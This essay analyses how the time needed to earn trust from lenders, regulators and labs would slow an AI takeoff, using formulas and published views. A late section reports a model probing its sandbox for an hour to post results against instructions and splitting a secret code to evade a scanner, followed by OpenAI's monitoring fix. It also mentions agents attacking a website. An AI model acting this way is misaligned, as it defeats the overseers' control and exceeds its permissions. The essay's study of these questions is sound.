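Dividing authority offers less protection if everyone involved talks to the applicant. If three people must agree and each decides separately after a conversation, the ordinary newcomer succeeds 0.6 percent of the time and the persuasive AI about 10 percent. Both succeed less often than with a single officer, but the AI's advantage grows from about 2.5 times to 17 times. Persuasion therefore matters least when some of the people who decide never meet the applicant, and it also matters less when collateral covers the loan.

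Personal trust still matters when institutions are involved. Uzzi found that firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest rates, which suggests that a lender's opinion of a borrower influences the terms. A convinced loan officer might also write a more favourable report, which would raise *q* as well as *p*.

Not every large decision goes through an institution, either. A rich investor can hand over $20 million without asking a committee, and the engineer needs only one such investor. Some individuals also control things worth far more than their own money, like the open-source maintainer who refused to approve malicious code when pressed by an AI agent. An AI that relied on persuasion would do best to look for people like these. We can infer little from the experiments about how often it would succeed, because participants were asked to risk at most a pound or a few minutes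 with an app.

### Testing persuasion on professional lenders

Researchers could run a cheap first test by adapting the trust game in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Each participant started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to an AI. The points were tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants came out ahead only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received, so the number of points they sent measured their trust. Researchers could let the AI talk to participants first, then add the kinds of checks a bank uses, one at a time. They could show participants what the AI had returned in earlier games, require three participants to agree before any points are sent, or let participants demand a deposit from the AI.

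A more realistic test would use professional lenders and old loan applications with the names removed. The researchers would already know which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay the lenders by results without waiting years. An AI or a trained human would speak for each borrower. Some lenders would decide alone after the conversation. Others would decide in committees that could check the claims and ask for collateral, and that included members who had not taken part in the conversation. The researchers would also vary the length of the record in each file and whether the lenders knew they were dealing with an AI.

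The most useful result would be the number of years of good history that persuasion can replace. If committees lent as much to newcomers represented by an AI as to borrowers with three-year records represented by a human, the AI's persuasive skill would have replaced three years of good history. The repayment data would show whether lenders who listened to the AI lost more money. If they did not, the AI may have explained good plans well.

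Such an experiment would need many committees, since each makes only one decision per application. If each committee made one decision, the researchers would need about 40 committees in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 46 versus 18 percent. If the bank's checks reduced the difference to 30 versus 20 percent, they would need about 290 in each group, or about 1,700 lenders in total with three to a committee.

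## How far the delay slows an AI takeoff

Guarantees, pooled records, stakes and persuasion can shorten the wait for trust, but they rarely remove it. How much the remaining wait would slow an AI depends on how much other work there is to do and on whether the AI has to wait only once or before each larger deal.

### Faster work, same wait

Suppose a project takes 36 months, with 24 months of work and 12 months of waiting for a lender or regulator to trust the people behind it. An AI that works fifty times faster finishes the work in about two weeks, but the project still takes 12.5 months, so it is only 2.9 times faster overall.

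If the work takes *w* months, the wait takes *t* months and the AI does the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

(*w* + *t*) ÷ (*w*/*s* + *t*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program. However large *s* is, the gain can't exceed (*w* + *t*) ÷ *t*, which is 3 in this example.

Shortening the wait raises that ceiling. These are the gains over the original 36 months:

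| Speed of the work | 12-month wait | 6-month wait | 2-month wait | No wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 50 times faster | 2.9 | 5.6 | 14.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 times faster | 3.0 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 1,500 |

With a 12-month wait, an AI that is already fifty times faster gains almost nothing by becoming a thousand times faster. It would gain much more by looking for a guarantor or offering collateral.

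The work and the wait often overlap, since a company can apply for a permit while it designs the factory. If they overlap completely, the human project takes 24 months and the 12-month wait doesn't lengthen it. The AI's project takes 12 months, nearly all of it waiting. Past projects may be a poor guide to how long a lack of trust would delay an AI, because slow human work has hidden some of the delay.

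### A single wait postpones growth

Suppose an AI company could double its business every three months, but a regulator wants to watch it for a year before letting it start. Without the wait, the business would grow a thousandfold in about 30 months. With the wait, this would take about 42 months, because the company would start a year later but then grow just as fast.

If we apply Bostrom's bands to influence instead of capability, both 30 and 42 months count as a moderate takeoff. A year's delay could still matter a lot to a government that used it to prepare. It would also matter to the company if its rivals did not have to wait, because a rival that started a year earlier would stay 16 times as large.

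A single wait could make the change more abrupt. If the AI's ability doubled every three months while the regulator watched for a year, the company would have a system 16 times as capable by the time it could start. The regulator would then have to decide whether the evidence about older versions applied to the new one, as with Waymo's software updates.

### When each deal has to earn the next

The need for trust lowers the growth rate itself only if the wait recurs. Suppose each successful deal takes *d* months and lets the next one be *m* times larger. The size of the largest deal can then grow by a factor of at most

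*m*^(12/*d*)

a year.

| Terms | Maximum growth in a year | Time from a $1 million deal to a $1 billion deal |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 6 months | 100-fold | 18 months |
| Twofold every 3 months | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold every 24 months | About 3-fold | 6 years |
| Twofold every 12 months | 2-fold | About 10 years |

The engineer went from $100,000 to $20 million in six years, an average of 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue, from customers who could test Claude and cancel, doubled about every three months, which is about 16-fold a year. The comparison is rough because revenue comes from many separate deals, but it suggests that how much the delay slows a takeoff depends heavily on what the AI is asking for.

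The AI can't set *m* or *d* by itself. Lenders will choose a smaller *m* if they worry that a swindler might repay $100 million in order to steal $1 billion, and *d* can't fall below the outcome lag.

The formula gives an upper limit, not a forecast. If a company can only build three times as many data centres each year, it gains nothing from being able to borrow 100 times as much. The limit applies to the size of each deal, not the total. A thousand separate $1 million deals add up to $1 billion, which helps an AI that answers customers' questions but not one that needs to build a power station. A guarantee can let a borrower skip several steps at once, as Fluidstack's did.

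### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A new method has to become a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations, laws and habits then have to change to make good use of it.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to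 have large effects because firms had to reorganise around them.

Little of that delay came from distrust. A factory owner could fully trust an electric motor and still have a building that didn't suit it. Suppose that in the 36-month project, only three of the 12 months of waiting are due to a lack of trust and the other nine to reorganisation. Removing the wait for trust would then raise the gain from 2.9-fold to only 3.8-fold. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's influence will grow slowly, but a lack of trust may be a small part of the reason.

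Trust matters more in their evidence about high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because it is hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail. For example, the medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A hospital would have been right to wait for the tool's record at other hospitals before using it.

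Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Hanson quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who argues that generative AI can spread quickly because people can reach it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a technology without using it much. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The survey predates most of the growth in Anthropic's revenue, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI has spread since.

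Slow institutions also delay only people who need their cooperation. In a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor notes that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

### When people can't check all the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit growth. The cost of having an AI do a task keeps falling, while checking the result still takes a person's time and experience. They therefore think growth will depend less on intelligence than on "the scarcity of trust". They point out that AI first became popular for uses such as chat, images and short pieces of code, where people could check the output in seconds.

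The queue of proposals at an open-source project is a small example of this, and adding qualified reviewers would shorten it. But Catalini and colleagues fear that fewer people will be able to check AI's work, because people learn to check work by first doing routine work, which AI is taking over.

This is weaker support than it might seem for premise 2, the claim that people grant money, goods or permission based on a track record. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will often use AI's work without checking it, because doing so is profitable. Suppose an AI writes 100,000 reports a week for a firm whose staff can check 1,000. Each unchecked report earns the firm $10, but one in 1,000 contains a mistake that does $20,000 of damage, an average of $20 per report. If the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, it gains an average of $5 from each unchecked report, while society as a whole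 loses $10.

A firm in this position won't wait for a track record. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy", where measured activity grows very fast but much of it is worth little. In their account, a shortage of trust limits how much people gain from AI, but not necessarily how quickly AI gains authority. Their model shows how this could happen but does not measure how many firms already behave this way.

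### Many slow projects at once

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that intelligence is not the only limit on progress. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Even these copies would be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physics. For example, an experiment on cells takes as long as the cells take to grow, and the next experiment often depends on the result.

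Yet Amodei expects AI to speed up biology greatly. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year of the kind that opens up many others, such as CRISPR gene editing, and thinks AI could raise that rate tenfold or more. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) summarises Amodei's forecast as 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade.

That is a five- to tenfold acceleration. If all research consisted of projects like the 36-month one, and the work were done fifty times faster, unavoidable waits could make up no more than about 18 percent of the original time for a fivefold gain, or about 8 percent for a tenfold gain. In the 36-month project, waits make up a third of the time.

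Amodei expects AI to shorten some of these waits over time, for example by improving the clinical trial system or finding laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He also thinks that many, perhaps most, major discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Waiting then delays the results without reducing their number. If laboratories start ten times as many projects a month, and each still has to wait a year, they will finish ten times as many a month after that year.

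The second argument is weaker where projects need approval from the same people. Ten times as many clinical trials would need far more patients and give regulators far more to review. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks existing institutions and laws will hold AI back more than Amodei predicts. The two disagree about how many waits there will be and how long they will last, and better evidence about AI's intelligence would not settle that.

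### Could AIs trade only with each other?

Grace argued that people might not give much power to AI systems whose values they can't verify. One reader replied that this problem ends once AIs can start their own companies, because they would then need to trust only each other, and they might be copies of one another.

Copies of the same model have better grounds for trusting each other than human strangers do. Each can consider what it would do in the other's position, and one copy's record is evidence about the rest. But two copies can have different instructions. If one is buying chips for one company and the other is selling them for another, they will aim for different prices, and either might bluff on its owner's behalf. A copy also has to check whether the other party is a copy and whether anyone has retrained it. And if the model is willing to deceive people to achieve its goals, its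 copies have reason to expect the same treatment from each other unless they all share the same goal.

Even copies with the same aims can be wrong to rely on each other's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI's work may have the same blind spots. Suppose a checker misses one fault in ten. Adding an independent, equally accurate checker would reduce the share of missed faults to one in 100. Adding a copy of the first checker might leave the share at one in ten, because the copy could miss the same faults, yet people would be more confident in the result.

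AIs that aren't copies of each other have less evidence about whether to trust one another. The public registry for AI agents shows how hard it can be for one agent to learn anything reliable about another when their owners don't know each other.

The larger difficulty is that AI companies need land, chips and electricity, which people own. Even if the world already has more than enough chips to run AIs that could overpower humanity, as the reader who replied to Grace believed, AIs would have to rent, buy or steal them from their owners. Catalini and colleagues cite work by the economists Jones and Tonetti, who find that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. The need to get supplies from wary humans could be one such link.

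Suppose a group of AI companies trust each other completely and could grow 100-fold a year. They buy electricity from a human-owned utility, which doubles their supply each year if they have paid their bills. If they also triple what they do with each unit of electricity every year, they can grow sixfold a year. They might get more electricity by paying in advance, like the poultry importers, but they would need the cash, and the utility would still have to build the power stations.

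The reply holds for a world in which AIs already own mines, chip factories and power stations. To acquire these without force or theft, AIs have to deal with people. They could do so quickly if people found it profitable to sell, and trust between copies of an AI would then speed up everything AI companies could do without outsiders.

### Trust inside an AI company

An AI company that automates its own research needs few new partners, because it already has chips, electricity and staff. The scenario *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff of this kind. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the relatively isolated laboratory in *AI 2027* with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and everyday use.

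Even an isolated company has to decide how far to trust its own AI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under supervision. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and report the results only on Slack, but the challenge's public rules said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a secret access code, so it split the code in two and put it back together later.

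OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, since each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the misconduct they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, OpenAI said that the model had not seriously circumvented the safeguards since.

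Unlike the engineer's bank, OpenAI could read the model's reasoning, stop it at any time and replay old situations without waiting for new ones to arise. It used this supervision in place of much of the track record. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about rare failures. Earlier models had stayed inside the sandbox partly because they gave up sooner, so their good conduct was a poor guide to how a more persistent model would behave.

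OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, so we can't calculate how much research time it cost. The formula for growing deals gives a rough idea of how regular checks would limit growth. Suppose each generation of AI has to work under supervision for a month before the company lets it build the next. Then there can be at most 12 generations a year, however fast the AI thinks. If each is 1.5 times as capable as the last, capability can grow about 130-fold in a year. With three months of supervision per generation, it can grow only about fivefold. There is no agreed unit of capability, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the result is to the length of the check.

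Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could get so far. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that it can't practise most things inside a laboratory. Programmers left a vast record of their work online, but there is no similar record of people negotiating with hostile groups or raising money for companies. He thinks simulations don't solve the problem, because some of the information doesn't exist until real customers react to a real product. An AI that improved itself using only internal tests would get better at those tests, but not necessarily at work outside the laboratory.

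If Reed is right, a lack of trust from outsiders limits an AI's capability as well as its influence, because it can't learn to run a large company until somebody lets it try. He admits that parts of his case are guesswork. An AI might get much of the practice it needs from work that requires little trust, such as drafting plans that a manager then corrects. The delay would be longest for skills it can learn only by making large decisions and dealing with the results.

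### Competition and accidents

Competition gives people a reason to trust an AI before it has much of a record. A firm may fear that a year of testing will leave it far behind rivals that skip it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people use "competitive pressures" to dismiss the obstacles to deployment too easily. Firms in a hurry still have to deal with court cases, regulation and old computer systems, and they can't make the courts rule sooner.

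Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition often leads companies to neglect safety, as it did in American mines, steamboats and meatpacking plants. Those companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves. In the example of the unchecked reports, a firm that had to pay for all the damage would lose $10 on each unchecked report and would go back to using only reports it could check.

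Narayanan and Kapoor also think caution can be an advantage. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise lost its permits and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason. A handful of companies is too few to establish that, but the case shows that a company can lose more time by rushing than it saves.

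An accident can also make a company more cautious about its own systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI says two developments made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. One was the incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

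The calculation of growing deals assumed that every deal succeeds. Suppose instead that each has an 80 percent chance of success and that one failure sends the AI back to the bottom:

| Terms | Average time from $1 million to $1 billion if no deal fails | If 5% of deals fail | If 20% of deals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 6 months | 18 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| Twofold every 12 months | About 10 years | About 13 years | About 42 years |

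Failures do far more damage to the slower climb because it needs ten successes in a row instead of three. An AI that can start again after a failure therefore has a strong reason to prefer large steps, even if they fail more often. When a large step fails, the AI's counterparties bear much of the loss.

The choice is less clear if one failure ends the climb for good, as it did for Cruise. With a 20 percent risk of failure at each step, the AI would have a 51 percent chance of completing the three large steps and an 11 percent chance of completing the ten small ones. Small steps should be safer, since each deal is closer in size to the one before, but each would need about a 94 percent chance of success for the AI to have the same 51 percent chance of completing all ten.
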